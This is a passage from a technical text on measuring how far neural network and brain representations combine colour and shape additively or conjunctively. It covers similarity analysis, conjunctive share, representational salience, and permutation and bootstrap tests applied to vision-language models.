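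The objection also concerns similarity, not lost information. Greff and colleagues note that the bound vectors can be retrieved by matrix multiplication if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others. According to *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), this retrieval is then exact, and it can still be highly accurate when the role vectors are not linearly independent. Four colour vectors with pairwise similarities of 0.5 are linearly independent. A fixed linear readout can therefore recover the exact shape vector from the table's multiplicative code, whatever the object's colour, even though the code is not a sum of its parts.

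The purpose of the analysis determines whether it matters that a multiplicative code and an arbitrary list of conjunctions can earn similar scores. Interference in visual search depends on the overlap between embeddings, and a multiplicative code with unrelated feature values has none. For generalisation to a new combination, such as a blue T, it matters more whether the network has a rule for building the embedding from parts it already knows. A multiplicative code has such a rule, unlike an arbitrary list of conjunctions.

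### Sums and products in brain data

Ciapparelli, Marelli and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality in the semantic network*, used representational similarity analysis to compare such rules directly. They reanalysed brain scans of 85 people from four studies in which participants read two-word phrases such as "ski jacket". Each word had a 400-dimensional vector that a language model had learned from about 2.8 billion words of text. From these, they built a vector for each phrase in three ways:

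- The additive model sums the two word vectors.
- The multiplicative model multiplies them entry by entry.
- The third model, CAOSS, multiplies the first word's vector by one matrix and the second word's by another, then adds the results.

Like the matrix method that Wattenberg and Viégas describe, CAOSS is still a sum of parts, but each word's part depends on the word's position. It therefore distinguishes a dog house from a house dog, which the other two models cannot do.

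Entry-by-entry multiplication keeps only the diagonal of the tensor product's table. *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (2018) treats it as a special case or a relative of the tensor product. In the paper's experiments with digit sequences, entry-by-entry multiplication needed 60-dimensional vectors to do about as well as the tensor product did with 20 dimensions. The similarities no longer multiply exactly, but a shared word has much the same effect. If every entry in the shared word's vector is 1 or −1, that word drops out of the similarity altogether, as "fuzzy" does.

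Ciapparelli and colleagues use "compositional" differently from Haputhanthri and colleagues. Ciapparelli's group counts multiplication as true composition and treats the additive model as a baseline for two meanings that are active at the same time without being combined. A brain region they describe as compositional may therefore have a code with a substantial conjunctive part.

The researchers compared each model's matrix with those of four brain regions using partial rank correlations, which remove what other matrices can explain. The control matrices covered spelling, word frequency, concreteness and the scanning run. The results for the two regions with a significant match were as follows, with 0.0125 as the threshold for significance after correcting for the number of regions:

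| Model | Left angular gyrus: Z | p | Left inferior frontal gyrus: Z | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First word only | 1.21 | 0.113 | 2.14 | 0.016 |
| Second word only | 2.89 | 0.002 | 1.48 | 0.069 |
| Additive | 3.56 | < 0.001 | 2.00 | 0.023 |
| Multiplicative | 1.32 | 0.093 | 2.30 | 0.011 |
| CAOSS | 0.50 | 0.309 | 0.02 | 0.493 |

The rows for single words serve the same purpose as separate colour and shape templates. They suggest that the additive model's match in the left angular gyrus comes largely from the second word. The researchers then varied the weights of the two words from 0.1 to 0.9 and found that the angular gyrus was weighted towards the second word and the inferior frontal gyrus towards the first, patterns that an additive model with equal weights would have hidden.

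The researchers conclude that the left inferior frontal gyrus represents phrases multiplicatively. Two further results support this. The multiplicative model also matched that region in a study where participants only had to spot repeated words (p = 0.014), and it was the only model with significant clusters in a search across the wider language areas, including one in the same region.

The evidence for multiplication over addition is weaker than it seems. In the inferior frontal gyrus, the multiplicative model has a Z of 2.30 and the additive model 2.00, so only the multiplicative model passes the threshold. But the main analysis tested whether each model's correlation was above zero, not whether one was higher than the other. The expansion above also shows that a product of word vectors can contain additive parts, so the two models should partly match the same data.

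A stricter analysis would measure what multiplication explains beyond the single words and their sum. Ciapparelli and colleagues ran such an analysis on the 45 phrases that had their own vector in the language model, and found no significant clusters for any model. With so few phrases, they could easily have missed a real effect, so it is too early to treat this study as evidence against the behavioural results of Martin and Doumas, which favour addition.

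## Measuring the conjunctive part directly

The compositional and conjunctive scores both depend on the whole similarity matrix, so neither isolates the part of a code that is specific to conjunctions. An analyst can measure that part directly by checking how far the embeddings depart from a sum of colour and shape vectors. In a crossed design, every embedding can be written as

$$f(c,s) = m + u_c + v_s + w_{cs}$$

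Here $m$ is the average of all the embeddings, $u_{red}$ is the average of the red objects minus $m$, and $v_L$ is the average of the Ls minus $m$. The remainder is

$$w_{cs} = f(c,s) - m - u_c - v_s$$

If the code is a sum of parts, $w_{cs}$ is zero for every conjunction, so a single nonzero $w_{cs}$ means that no choice of colour and shape vectors can sum to the embeddings exactly.

### A worked example

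Suppose a network with three units produces these four embeddings:

| Conjunction | Embedding | $m$ | $u_c$ | $v_s$ | $w_{cs}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red L | (8, 4, 6) | (5, 5, 5) | (2, 1, 0) | (1, −2, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |
| red T | (6, 8, 4) | (5, 5, 5) | (2, 1, 0) | (−1, 2, 0) | (0, 0, −1) |
| blue L | (4, 2, 4) | (5, 5, 5) | (−2, −1, 0) | (1, −2, 0) | (0, 0, −1) |
| blue T | (2, 6, 6) | (5, 5, 5) | (−2, −1, 0) | (−1, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |

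The first two units respond to both colour and shape, but each response is still the sum of a colour effect and a shape effect. The third unit's response is 6 for red L and blue T and 4 for the other two combinations, so neither colour nor shape alone can predict it.

The contrast used earlier to check a crossed design, $d = f(red,L) - f(red,T) - f(blue,L) + f(blue,T)$, gives the same result in one step. The mean, colour and shape parts cancel, leaving $d$ = (0, 0, 4), which is four times $w_{red,L}$.

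The analyst doesn't need the embeddings to find the length of $d$, because the table of dot products is enough. Multiplying out the contrast gives

$$\lVert d\rVert^2 = \text{(4 squared lengths)} - 2\,\text{(4 pairs sharing one value)} + 2\,\text{(2 pairs sharing none)}$$

where each bracket stands for a sum of dot products. In the example this is 344 − 2 × 296 + 2 × 132 = 16, the squared length of (0, 0, 4).

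The contrast can also be computed from squared distances, which gives it a geometric interpretation. The four embeddings are the corners of a quadrilateral whose sides connect objects that share a feature value. Under a compositional code this quadrilateral is a parallelogram, so the sum of its squared sides equals the sum of its squared diagonals. Here each of the four squared sides is 24 and each of the two squared diagonals is 40, so the difference is again 96 − 80 = 16.

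Cosines are less suitable, because dividing each embedding by its length can mean that the code is no longer a sum of fixed parts. Suppose a purely compositional code has a vector of length 2 for red and vectors of length 1 for blue, L and T, all at right angles. With dot products, the contrast is exactly 0. With cosines, the contrast has a squared length of about 0.14, so the code appears to have a small conjunctive part.

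### From the contrast to a share

The length of $d$ depends on the scale of the embeddings, so a comparison between layers or models requires a ratio. The conjunctive share is the fraction of the embeddings' stimulus-related variance that is specific to conjunctions. To calculate it, the analyst averages the dot products in four groups:

- $K_2$ for each conjunction with itself
- $K_c$ for pairs that share only their colour
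- $K_s$ for pairs that share only their shape
- $K_0$ for pairs that share neither

Suppose that each embedding is the sum of a common vector, a colour vector, a shape vector and a vector for the conjunction, all unrelated to each other. Then $K_0$ is the squared length of the common vector. $K_c$ also includes the squared length of the colour part, $K_s$ that of the shape part, and $K_2$ those of all the parts. The conjunctive part is therefore what $K_2$ contains beyond the others:

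$$\text{conjunctive share} = \frac{K_2 - K_c - K_s + K_0}{K_2 - K_0}$$

In the worked example, the four averages are 86, 74, 74 and 66, so the conjunctive share is 4/20, or 20%. Colour and shape each account for 8/20, or 40%.

The numerator also equals a quarter of the average $\lVert d\rVert^2$ over every two-by-two subset of the design. With four colours and four shapes, there are 36 subsets. Averaging over them is safer than choosing one, because a network may combine some colours and shapes additively but not others.

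One could also compare the squared lengths of $u_c$, $v_s$ and $w_{cs}$ in the table, which are 5, 5 and 1. The conjunctive part then gets 1/11 of the variance, or 9%. The two percentages differ because vectors that are specific to conjunctions also shift the averages for red, blue, L and T, and comparing squared lengths attributes these shifts to colour and shape. Even for a purely conjunctive code, that comparison would attribute only 33% of the variance to conjunctions in a two-by-two design and 60% in a four-by-four design. The formula with the four averages gives 100% in both designs, and exactly γ for the mixed codes described earlier.

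### Fitting the templates together

The same calculation can take the form of a regression. As before, let $A$ and $B$ mark matching colours and matching shapes, so that $AB$ is the conjunctive template. The analyst then fits

$$K = \beta_0 + \beta_c A + \beta_s B + \beta_{cs} AB$$

to the full matrix of dot products. The four coefficients can match the four group averages exactly, so in the example the fit gives $\beta_0 = 66$, $\beta_c = 8$, $\beta_s = 8$ and $\beta_{cs} = 4$. The conjunctive share is $\beta_{cs}$ divided by the sum of the last three.

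The main problem with the conjunctive score is that even a purely compositional code scores 0.632. Fitting the templates together solves this by giving such a code a $\beta_{cs}$ of 0, because colour and shape already account for all of its similarities. It also doesn't matter if colour has a larger effect than shape, since each has its own coefficient. The regression still needs the diagonal, because $AB$ is 0 everywhere else.

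For a complete crossed design, the regression provides no information beyond the group averages. Its advantage is that the analyst can include other templates, such as one for similarity in size or in raw pixels, and see whether $\beta_{cs}$ changes.

### Partial correlations and the published scores

A partial correlation is a related way to separate the templates. The analyst removes from both the observed matrix and the conjunctive template whatever the compositional template predicts, then correlates what is left. If $r_C$ is the compositional score, $r_J$ the conjunctive score and $r$ the correlation between the templates, this is

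$$r_{J\cdot C} = \frac{r_J - r\,r_C}{\sqrt{(1-r_C^2)(1-r^2)}}$$

The formula needs only the scores, so one can apply it to the results of Haputhanthri and colleagues. With template values of 1, 1/2 and 0, the Pearson correlation and all 256 entries, $r$ is 0.632. On the same assumptions, the scores also determine the conjunctive share of the averaged similarity matrix:

$$\text{share} = \frac{(r_J - r\,r_C)/\sqrt{15}}{(r_J - r\,r_C)/\sqrt{15} + (r_C - r\,r_J)/\sqrt{24}}$$

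The numbers 15 and 24 come from the variances of the two templates.

| Model | Partial conjunctive correlation | Apparent conjunctive share |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.14 | 9% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.09 | 10% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.11 | 21% |

The two columns rank the models differently. Gemma has a lower partial correlation than Qwen but more than twice the apparent share. A partial correlation measures how consistently the leftover similarities follow the conjunctive template, so it is a poor measure of how large the conjunctive part is. A noiseless mixed code with equal colour and shape parts has a partial correlation of 1 whether its conjunctive part makes up 1% or 90% of each embedding's squared length. Scatter among the similarities lowers the partial correlation, and so does an imbalance between colour and shape, because the compositional template assumes that they are equal. Gemma's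 similarities vary a lot in ways that neither template explains, so its partial correlation is low despite the larger share.

Haputhanthri and colleagues don't say which entries of the matrix they used, but these calculations also help identify them. If they had used one triangle plus the diagonal, $r$ would be 0.746 and the partial correlations would be −0.25, −0.15 and just below 0. But when every embedding is compared with itself, the conjunctive part is an average of squared lengths and can't be negative. So if the templates have the assumed values and the correlation is Pearson's, the researchers must have used the full matrix.

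The shares in the table are only apparent because they come from correlations instead of dot products, combine all layers, and include any noise in the averaged embeddings. The noise is the most serious problem because it pushes the share in a known direction.

### Why noise looks conjunctive

Each averaged embedding keeps some noise from the particular images averaged. When the analyst compares the average with itself, this noise looks like a conjunctive part. If the noise has a squared length of ν, $K_2$ rises by ν while $K_c$, $K_s$ and $K_0$ hardly change, so the numerator of the conjunctive share also rises by ν.

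In the earlier example, averaging 81 independent images left a remainder with a squared length of about 0.25. For a purely compositional code with colour and shape vectors of length 1, that gives an apparent conjunctive share of 0.25/2.25, or 11%, although the true share is 0. This is more than the 9% for Qwen. Haputhanthri and colleagues describe taking one average per conjunction and don't mention splitting the images, so we can't tell from their scores how much of the 9% is noise.

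With two independent sets of images, the analyst can compute the contrast separately in each set, giving $d_1$ and $d_2$, and use the dot product $d_1 \cdot d_2$ in place of the squared length. Because the errors in the two sets are unrelated, their effects on the dot product cancel on average. If the true contrast is (0, 0, 4) and the two estimates are (1, 0, 4) and (−1, 1, 4), the squared lengths are 17 and 18, both above the true value of 16, and the dot product is 15. A single dot product can be too high or too low, but such estimates are not too high on average.

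They can also be negative if the true conjunctive part is small. Replacing negative values with 0 before averaging over layers or splits would bring back the upward bias.

### The procedure in order

1. Collect two sets of images for every conjunction, with the same mix of positions, sizes and backgrounds across conjunctions but different images in each set.
2. At each layer, average the embeddings of each conjunction separately in the two sets. If a few dimensions dominate, standardise all dimensions first, using a larger collection of images.
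3. Compute the dot product of every average in the first set with every average in the second.
4. Average the entries in the four groups to get $K_2$, $K_c$, $K_s$ and $K_0$, and calculate the colour, shape and conjunctive parts.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with other divisions of the images. Average the numerators and the denominators separately, and only then divide.
6. Do the same for the raw pixels and for an untrained copy of the network.

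An analyst with only one set of images per conjunction can still avoid comparing any image with itself. A set of 81 images contains 3,240 pairs of different images, and averaging the dot products of those pairs gives $K_2$. If all conjunctions appear in the same 81 positions, the analyst should also leave out pairs in the same position when calculating the other three averages. Otherwise a shared effect of position would raise those averages but not $K_2$, and the conjunctive share would be too low.

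If the two sets use different positions, the procedure discards as noise any part specific to both the conjunction and the place, such as the earlier "red L in the top left corner", because it doesn't recur. To measure that part, the analyst needs two sets with the same positions but different typefaces or backgrounds, and has to calculate the conjunctive part at each position before averaging.

The raw pixels in step 6 are useful because a picture of a coloured letter is already partly conjunctive. Pixels inside the letter differ from the background by an amount that depends on the ink, and pixels outside it don't differ, so the image is a product of a shape mask and an ink colour rather than a sum. On a white background, the changes that red and blue ink make to the three colour channels have a cosine of 1/2. If two letters of equal area also have half of their pixels in common, the conjunctive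 share of the raw pixels is one third. A conjunctive part in an early layer may therefore come from the image, and a network with an additive code has to remove it.

### Representational salience

In *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025) developed a measure that agrees with the conjunctive share and extends to more than two features. They used it to study how well networks generalise to new combinations. Their theory concerns "compositionally structured" representations, in which the dot product of two inputs depends only on how many components (here, feature values) they share.

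The term "compositionally structured" is easy to misread because it covers a purely conjunctive code as well as a purely compositional code with equal colour and shape parts. The conjunctive code's dot products are 1 when two stimuli share both colour and shape, and 0 otherwise. To meet the definition, a code must treat all colours alike and all shapes alike, and give colour and shape equal weight. In an appendix, Lippl and Stachenfeld also allow the dot product to depend on which components match, so that colour can matter more than shape.

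Their measure is called representational salience. For a set $J$ of features, let $\text{Sim}(J)$ be the dot product of two inputs that match on exactly those features. The unnormalised salience is the part of this similarity that smaller sets don't already explain:

$$\bar S(J) = \text{Sim}(J) - \sum_{J' \subsetneq J} \bar S(J')$$

The sum covers every smaller set contained in $J$, including the empty set, for which $\bar S$ is the similarity of inputs that match on nothing. Dividing each $\bar S(J)$ by the total over all non-empty sets gives the salience $S(J)$.

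With colour and shape, $\text{Sim}(J)$ is $K_0$, $K_c$, $K_s$ or $K_2$. The recursion gives $K_c - K_0$ for colour, $K_s - K_0$ for shape, and

$$K_2 - (K_c - K_0) - (K_s - K_0) - K_0 = K_2 - K_c - K_s + K_0$$

for the conjunction. The total is $K_2 - K_0$, so the salience of the conjunction is the conjunctive share. Where similarities vary within a group, Lippl and Stachenfeld suggest using their average, as above. The worked example has saliences of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

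With three features, salience also separates pairwise conjunctions from the three-way conjunction. For example, if the letters varied in size too, salience could distinguish a network with a part for "red L" from one with parts only for "large red L", "small red L" and so on.

Lippl and Stachenfeld calculated how salience changes with depth in very wide networks with random weights, whose inputs represent three features separately. As layers are added, the salience of single features falls, the salience of pairs rises and then falls, and the salience of the full conjunction keeps growing. They prove that the full conjunction's salience approaches 1 with increasing depth in networks with ReLU units, which output 0 for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. An extremely deep network of this kind would therefore represent only full conjunctions.

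Their formula for ReLU layers shows how fast this happens for two features. Starting from a purely compositional code with similarities of 1, 1/2 and 0, and with no bias terms, one random layer changes the similarities to 1, 0.61 and 0.32. The conjunctive share is then 15%, and it rises to 25% after a second layer. The compositional score after one layer is still above 0.99, so the change would be easy to miss. These networks have learned nothing, which is why an untrained copy is an important baseline. The exact numbers don't carry over to vision-language models, which have layers of finite width and shortcut connections that carry embeddings around each layer.

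Salience also varies with the input in trained networks. Lippl and Stachenfeld trained convolutional networks, which combine information from neighbouring pixels first, on images containing two handwritten digits. The two features were the digits' identities, and the researchers varied the distance between the digits. They expected nearby digits to produce a more conjunctive code because the same local units would respond to both. In an intermediate layer, the salience of single digits was lower when the digits were closer together, so the salience of their conjunction was higher. A letter's colour and shape are in the same place, so a similar effect could make them hard to keep separate, but this experiment didn't test that.

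### Comparing colour spaces across objects

Researchers have also looked for conjunctive codes with designs that don't use the contrast. In *Conjunctive Coding of Color and Shape in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Taylor and Xu (2019) studied AlexNet, a network trained to recognise objects. They used 540 objects, each in 36 hues of equal average luminance and saturation. At every layer, they computed a matrix of dissimilarities between the 36 colours of each object, then correlated these matrices across objects. If the network represents colour independently of shape, red and orange should be about as far apart for a chair as for a shoe.

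The correlations between objects fell from lower to higher layers. The result was the same when the researchers replaced the objects' textures with a uniform colour. Objects with similar shapes had somewhat more similar colour matrices, but the correlations were only 0.1 to 0.3. Taylor and Xu conclude that networks trained to recognise objects naturally develop conjunctive coding of colour and shape.

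A drop in these correlations is good evidence against a sum of parts if the dissimilarities are Euclidean distances. Under a compositional code, the difference between a red chair and an orange chair is $u_{red} - u_{orange}$, and so is the difference between a red shoe and an orange shoe, so the matrices for chairs and shoes would be identical. However, Taylor and Xu don't name their dissimilarity measure. If they used 1 minus the correlation, a compositional code could give somewhat different matrices, because that measure also depends on the rest of the embedding.

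A high correlation is weaker evidence for a compositional code. In the raw pixels of uniformly coloured objects on a fixed background, changing an object's colour has an effect proportional to its area. The distances between colours then differ between objects only in scale, which correlation ignores. The colour matrices would correlate perfectly even though the pixels are a product of shape and colour and the contrast is not zero. Lower layers of AlexNet could therefore have similar colour matrices without having an additive code.

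The trend Taylor and Xu report in AlexNet may come as much from the architecture as from learning object recognition. Lippl and Stachenfeld's calculations show that depth alone can make a random network more conjunctive, and Taylor and Xu report no comparison with an untrained AlexNet.

### Comparing a pair with its parts

If a conjunction's embedding is a sum of parts, it should resemble the parts presented alone. In *Hippocampal pattern separation supports reinforcement learning*, Ballard, Wagner and McClure (2019) tested this with brain scans of 32 people. The features A, B and C were pictures of a face, a house and a body part, assigned differently between runs. Participants saw B alone, C alone, A with B (AB), or A with C (AC), and reacted quickly to a target that sometimes followed. The target followed AB or C 70% of the time and B or AC 30% of the time, so no single picture predicted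 it.

The researchers first used a regression similar to the one above, fitting the similarities between trials with one template for repetitions of the same stimulus, another for pairs of stimuli that shared a picture, and several control templates. Because each stimulus appeared in many trials, its repetitions were separate measurements, and the diagonal problem didn't arise. In the hippocampus, a region important for memory, repetitions of the same stimulus were highly similar, but sharing a picture had no detectable effect. Sharing a picture did have an effect in all four other regions. We would expect this pattern if the hippocampus had a more conjunctive code than the other regions.

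Ballard and colleagues then compared the activity with average patterns for houses and body parts from a separate set of scans. In the hippocampus, activity for a single picture resembled the pattern for its category, but activity for a pair showed no significant resemblance (p = 0.116). They interpret this as evidence that the hippocampal pattern for a pair is not a mixture of the patterns for its parts.

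An additive code also predicts that a pair will resemble each of its parts less than a part presented alone does, so a weaker resemblance doesn't by itself rule out a mixture. If the patterns for two parts are equally long and at right angles, their sum has a cosine of only 0.71 with each part, whereas a part presented alone has a cosine of 1 with itself. With noisy data, the smaller value may not reach significance. The finding is more convincing because the drop was significantly larger in the hippocampus than in two nearby cortical regions. But a direct test would fit a sum of the parts to the pair's pattern and measure what is left over in independent data.

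The four stimuli in fact allow such a test, because they cross the presence of A with the choice between B and C. Under a sum of parts,

$$f(AB) - f(AC) - f(B) + f(C) = 0$$

The task makes a non-zero result hard to interpret. AB and C, which have plus signs, usually preceded the target, and AC and B usually didn't. A region that only tracked the chance of a target would therefore have a large contrast without representing any conjunction of pictures. The same could happen in a network. If a model is prompted to answer "yes" to a red L or a blue T and "no" to a red T or a blue L, a representation of the answer looks like a conjunctive part.

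### Regression with a conjunction template

Kikumoto and Mayr (2020), in *Conjunctive Representations that Integrate Stimuli, Responses, and Rules*, fitted feature and conjunction templates together to recordings of electrical brain activity. In each trial, participants saw a rule such as "vertical" and then a dot in one corner of a square. They had to press the key for the corner the rule would move the dot to. The three rules and four corners made 12 combinations of rule, stimulus and response.

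Similarity analysis normally needs averages over many trials, but Kikumoto and Mayr wanted a value for every moment of each trial. They trained a classifier to identify the combination from brain activity and applied it to trials not used in training. For each trial, the classifier gave a probability for every combination, and it tended to confuse combinations with similar activity patterns. They then regressed these probabilities on templates for rule, stimulus, response and their conjunction. As in the regression for colour and shape, the conjunction template was the product of the feature templates.

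The conjunction had a reliable effect of its own from shortly after the dot appeared until the response. Responses were faster on trials where the conjunction was stronger, even after accounting for the strength of the single features. A second experiment with four rules used separate templates for conjunctions of all three elements and for conjunctions of stimulus and response only, and both had an effect.

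The result of that experiment also depended on which templates the regression included. The effect of the rule diminished after the dot appeared when the conjunction templates were included, but persisted when they were left out. The rule and conjunction templates overlap, so an analysis with only feature templates can attribute the effect of a conjunctive code to a feature.

Classifier probabilities need some care, however, because they are not a linear measure of similarity. Suppose a purely compositional code of four colours and four shapes has similarities of 1, 1/2 and 0, and that a classifier assigns each conjunction a probability proportional to $e^{4s}$, where $s$ is the similarity. The probabilities are then 0.506 for the correct conjunction, 0.068 for each one that shares a feature value with it and 0.009 for each of the rest. The conjunction template would get a coefficient of

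$$0.506 - 0.068 - 0.068 + 0.009 \approx 0.38$$

which is about 76% of the difference between the highest and lowest probabilities, although the code has no conjunctive part. Taking the logarithm of the probabilities first brings the coefficient back to 0. For an artificial network there is usually no need for a classifier, since an analyst can record the embeddings exactly and compute their dot products.

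## Testing whether the result is reliable

A network normally gives the same embedding every time it processes the same image, so the scores for a fixed set of images contain no measurement error. The scores would still change somewhat with different images, different colours and shapes, or a network trained from different random starting weights. The analyst needs to know how much they would change and whether the conclusion would still hold.

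### Dependence between pairs

The 120 pairs of conjunctions come from only 16 embeddings. Each embedding appears in 15 pairs, so if the average for red L has an unusually large accidental remainder, all 15 of its similarities tend to fall together. The ordinary p-value for a correlation assumes that the pairs are independent observations, but Schütt and colleagues point out that comparisons of such matrices violate that assumption.

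A test that treats the distances as independent can produce too many false positives or too few. Suppose the 16 embeddings are pure noise in many dimensions, and the analyst compares them by squared Euclidean distance. Two distances that share a conjunction then correlate at 1/4, and the average of all 120 distances is only as precise as the average of 15 independent ones. With a 5% threshold, a template that marks the pairs containing red L would appear significant about 34% of the time. The compositional template would appear significant less than 1% of the time, because every conjunction in that template has the same number of similar partners and much of the shared error cancels.

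Using all 256 entries of the matrix also makes the ordinary p-value misleading. It tests the compositional score against 0, but a purely conjunctive code already scores 0.632 because of the diagonal.

### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test avoids both problems. The analyst randomly reassigns the 16 labels, such as "red L", to the 16 embeddings, reorders the rows and columns of the similarity matrix together, and recalculates the compositional score. After many shuffles, the p-value is

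$$p = \frac{b+1}{N+1}$$

where $N$ is the number of shuffles and $b$ is the number that score at least as high as the original labels. The shuffled matrices have the same dependence between pairs as the original, and their diagonals stay in place. For Gemma-3-12B, the shuffled scores would therefore centre on 0.29, the part of its score that comes from the diagonal, and not on 0.

The test needs enough conjunctions to make a small p-value possible. In a two-by-two design, the 24 possible orders produce only three different arrangements of the template, so the p-value can't fall below 1/3. A four-by-four design has about 18 billion arrangements. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* gives seven stimuli as the minimum, but its software requires 20 because the developers had not validated the test for very small sets.

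The null hypothesis is that the labels are unrelated to the similarities. Both a purely conjunctive code and a network that represents nothing about the letters fit this hypothesis. Rejecting it shows that colour, shape or both affect the similarities, but not that the code is a sum of parts, because a network that represents only colour would also lead to rejection.

P-values for this hypothesis would add little to the scores that Haputhanthri and colleagues published. If their templates have the values assumed earlier, the correlation over the 120 pairs is 0.48 for Gemma and higher for the other two models. Shuffling gives correlations with a standard deviation of at most 0.098, so even Gemma's correlation is almost five standard deviations above 0.

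Shuffling can't show which template fits better. The conjunctive score doesn't depend on which pairs have which similarities, so it is the same after every shuffle. A permutation test of the difference between the two scores is therefore equivalent to testing the compositional score alone. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* rules out using shuffling to compare any two templates, because shuffling simulates data unrelated to either.

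A restricted shuffle can at least check each feature separately. To test for a colour part, the analyst shuffles the colour labels among the four Ls, then separately among the four Ts, and so on. This keeps any shape part intact, but a colour part no longer lines up across shapes. A colour score well above the shuffled scores is evidence of a colour part that recurs across shapes. Swapping colour and shape in this procedure tests for a shape part.

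### Simulating a purely compositional network

To find out whether a code has a conjunctive part, the analyst should compare the data with what a purely compositional code would produce from equally variable images. This hypothesis, a sum of parts plus noise, is the additive null. The test works as follows:

1. Fit the common, colour and shape vectors to the averaged embeddings, and leave out the conjunctive remainder.
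2. Subtract from each image's embedding the average for its conjunction. The differences, or residuals, show how much single images vary.
3. Build a simulated data set by adding randomly drawn residuals to the fitted sums. Draw the same positions for every conjunction, so that effects of position common to all letters stay common.
4. Calculate the conjunctive share exactly as for the real data, including any division into two sets of images.
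5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 perhaps 1,000 times, and count how often the simulated share reaches the observed one.

Drawing whole residual vectors is better than adding independent noise to each unit, because the errors of different units are usually correlated. If the errors lie mostly along a few directions, the simulated shares vary more than they would if the same amount of noise were spread over thousands of units.

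For example, suppose a purely compositional code has colour and shape vectors of length 1, and the noise in each average of 81 images has a squared length of 0.25, spread evenly over ten dimensions. With a single set of images, the simulated conjunctive shares centre on 11%, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. An observed share of 9%, the apparent value for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, would be lower than most of these and so wouldn't be evidence of a conjunctive part. If the analyst instead divides the images into two sets, the simulated shares centre on 0, with a standard deviation of about 2.6 points, and an observed share of 9% would be more than three standard deviations above the centre. The noise level is invented, so the example doesn't show whether Qwen has a conjunctive part, but anyone with the embeddings of the individual images could run the test.

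Schütt and colleagues used a different null to check their tests for comparing models. They standardised two predicted matrices, averaged them, and simulated data from the result, so that both predictions fitted equally well. Applying this procedure to the compositional and conjunctive templates gives a mixed code in which 56% of each embedding's squared length is conjunctive. Rejecting this null in favour of the compositional template shows only that the conjunctive share is below 56%, so the code may still be partly conjunctive.

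With enough images, even a share of 0.5% will exceed the range simulated under the additive null, so the size of the share matters as well as the p-value. A share within that range may be real but too small to detect. In both cases, a confidence interval for the share is more informative, and computing it requires resampling the real data.

### Resampling images, feature values and networks

Bootstrapping estimates how much a result would vary if someone repeated the study. The analyst draws a new sample from the existing one, with replacement, so some items appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst recalculates the result for many such samples and uses the spread of these results to estimate the uncertainty. The conclusion generalises only to new examples of whatever the analyst resampled.

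Resampling the images of each conjunction shows whether the result would hold for other pictures of the same 16 letters. When the analyst divides the data in half, all copies of an image must stay in the same half. Otherwise, noise would again look like a conjunctive part.

Resampling feature values supports a claim about colours and shapes beyond the eight in the study. The analyst should resample whole colours and shapes rather than individual conjunctions, since each new colour would add four new conjunctions. Four values per feature are too few for this to work well. When four colours are drawn with replacement, only 9% of samples contain all four, and most of the rest contain just two or three. In simulations, Schütt and colleagues found that bootstrapping over stimuli overestimated the uncertainty with fewer than about 40 stimuli. A practical substitute is to leave out each of the eight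 feature values in turn and see whether any one of them drives the result.

Some studies don't need this broader claim. Schütt and colleagues give the example of research on how the brain represents movements of the five fingers, where there are no other fingers to generalise to. Studies of colours and shapes usually do need it, because someone who calls a network's code compositional rarely means only its code for red, green, blue and purple Ls, Ts, Hs and Es.

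Resampling trained networks supports claims about a training procedure. It requires several networks with the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights, which is feasible for small networks but very expensive for models with billions of parameters. Qwen, LLaVA and Gemma differ in architecture and training data, so it is more accurate to present them as three case studies than as a random sample. Even if they were a random sample, and each was equally likely to favour either template, all three would favour the compositional one by chance one time in eight.

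Brain researchers face the same problem with subjects and stimuli. Schütt and colleagues simulated experiments in which two models were equally accurate over a pool of 1,000 stimuli, but each experiment used only a small sample of the pool. Tests that accounted only for variation between subjects often showed a significant difference between the models. The false-positive rate grew with the number of subjects and reached 60% with 40 subjects, instead of the intended 5%. Adding subjects makes the average more precise, but they all see the same stimuli, so a model's chance advantage on those stimuli becomes more likely to appear statistically significant. An analyst who trained 40 networks and tested them all on the same 16 letters would run the same risk.

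Resampling subjects and stimuli together avoids these false positives but is too cautious, because it counts the measurement noise three times. Suppose that subjects contribute a variance of 1, stimuli 4 and noise 2, for a true total of 7. Resampling only subjects gives 1 + 2 = 3, resampling only stimuli gives 4 + 2 = 6, and resampling both gives 1 + 4 + 3 × 2 = 11. Schütt and colleagues combine the three estimates:

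$$2\,(\sigma^2_{\text{subjects}} + \sigma^2_{\text{stimuli}}) - \sigma^2_{\text{both}} = 2\,(3+6) - 11 = 7$$

In their simulations, this correction was accurate with at least 20 subjects and 40 stimuli. The toolbox by van den Bosch and colleagues implements such methods in Python. For artificial networks, retrained copies would take the place of subjects. However, the simulated subjects were different measurements of a single trained network, so the figure of 20 may not apply to retrained copies.

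### The noise ceiling

A compositional score of 0.62 could mean that the template is wrong or that the observed similarities are unreliable. The noise ceiling helps distinguish between these explanations. It is the score expected for the correct template given the noise in the data.

*A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* estimates it from several subjects. Correlating each subject's matrix with the average of all subjects gives an upper bound, which is too high because the average includes that subject. Correlating it with the average of the other subjects gives a lower bound. For a single network, the analyst can instead compute one matrix from each half of the images and correlate the two. If $r$ is that correlation, the ceiling for the matrix from all the images is approximately

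$$\sqrt{\frac{2r}{1+r}}$$

This formula assumes that the errors in the two halves are unrelated. If the halves correlate at 0.27, the ceiling is about 0.65, and a template that scores 0.62 explains 91% of the variation that any template could. The analyst then needs more images. If the halves correlate at 0.92, the ceiling is 0.98 and a template with the same score explains only 40% of that variation, so the analyst needs a better template.

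Including the diagonal would inflate the correlation here too, so it is safer to calculate both the score and the ceiling from only the 120 pairs. Gemma's score is then 0.48, which would account for 24% of the explainable variation if the ceiling is 0.98.

Gemma's noise ceiling may well be high. In the study by Savietto and colleagues, its similarities for pairs that shared a feature value did not overlap with those for pairs that shared none, which would be unlikely if averages of 81 images were very noisy. If the ceiling is also high for the layers in the later study, Gemma's low score reflects real structure that the compositional template misses, such as unequal weights for colour and shape.

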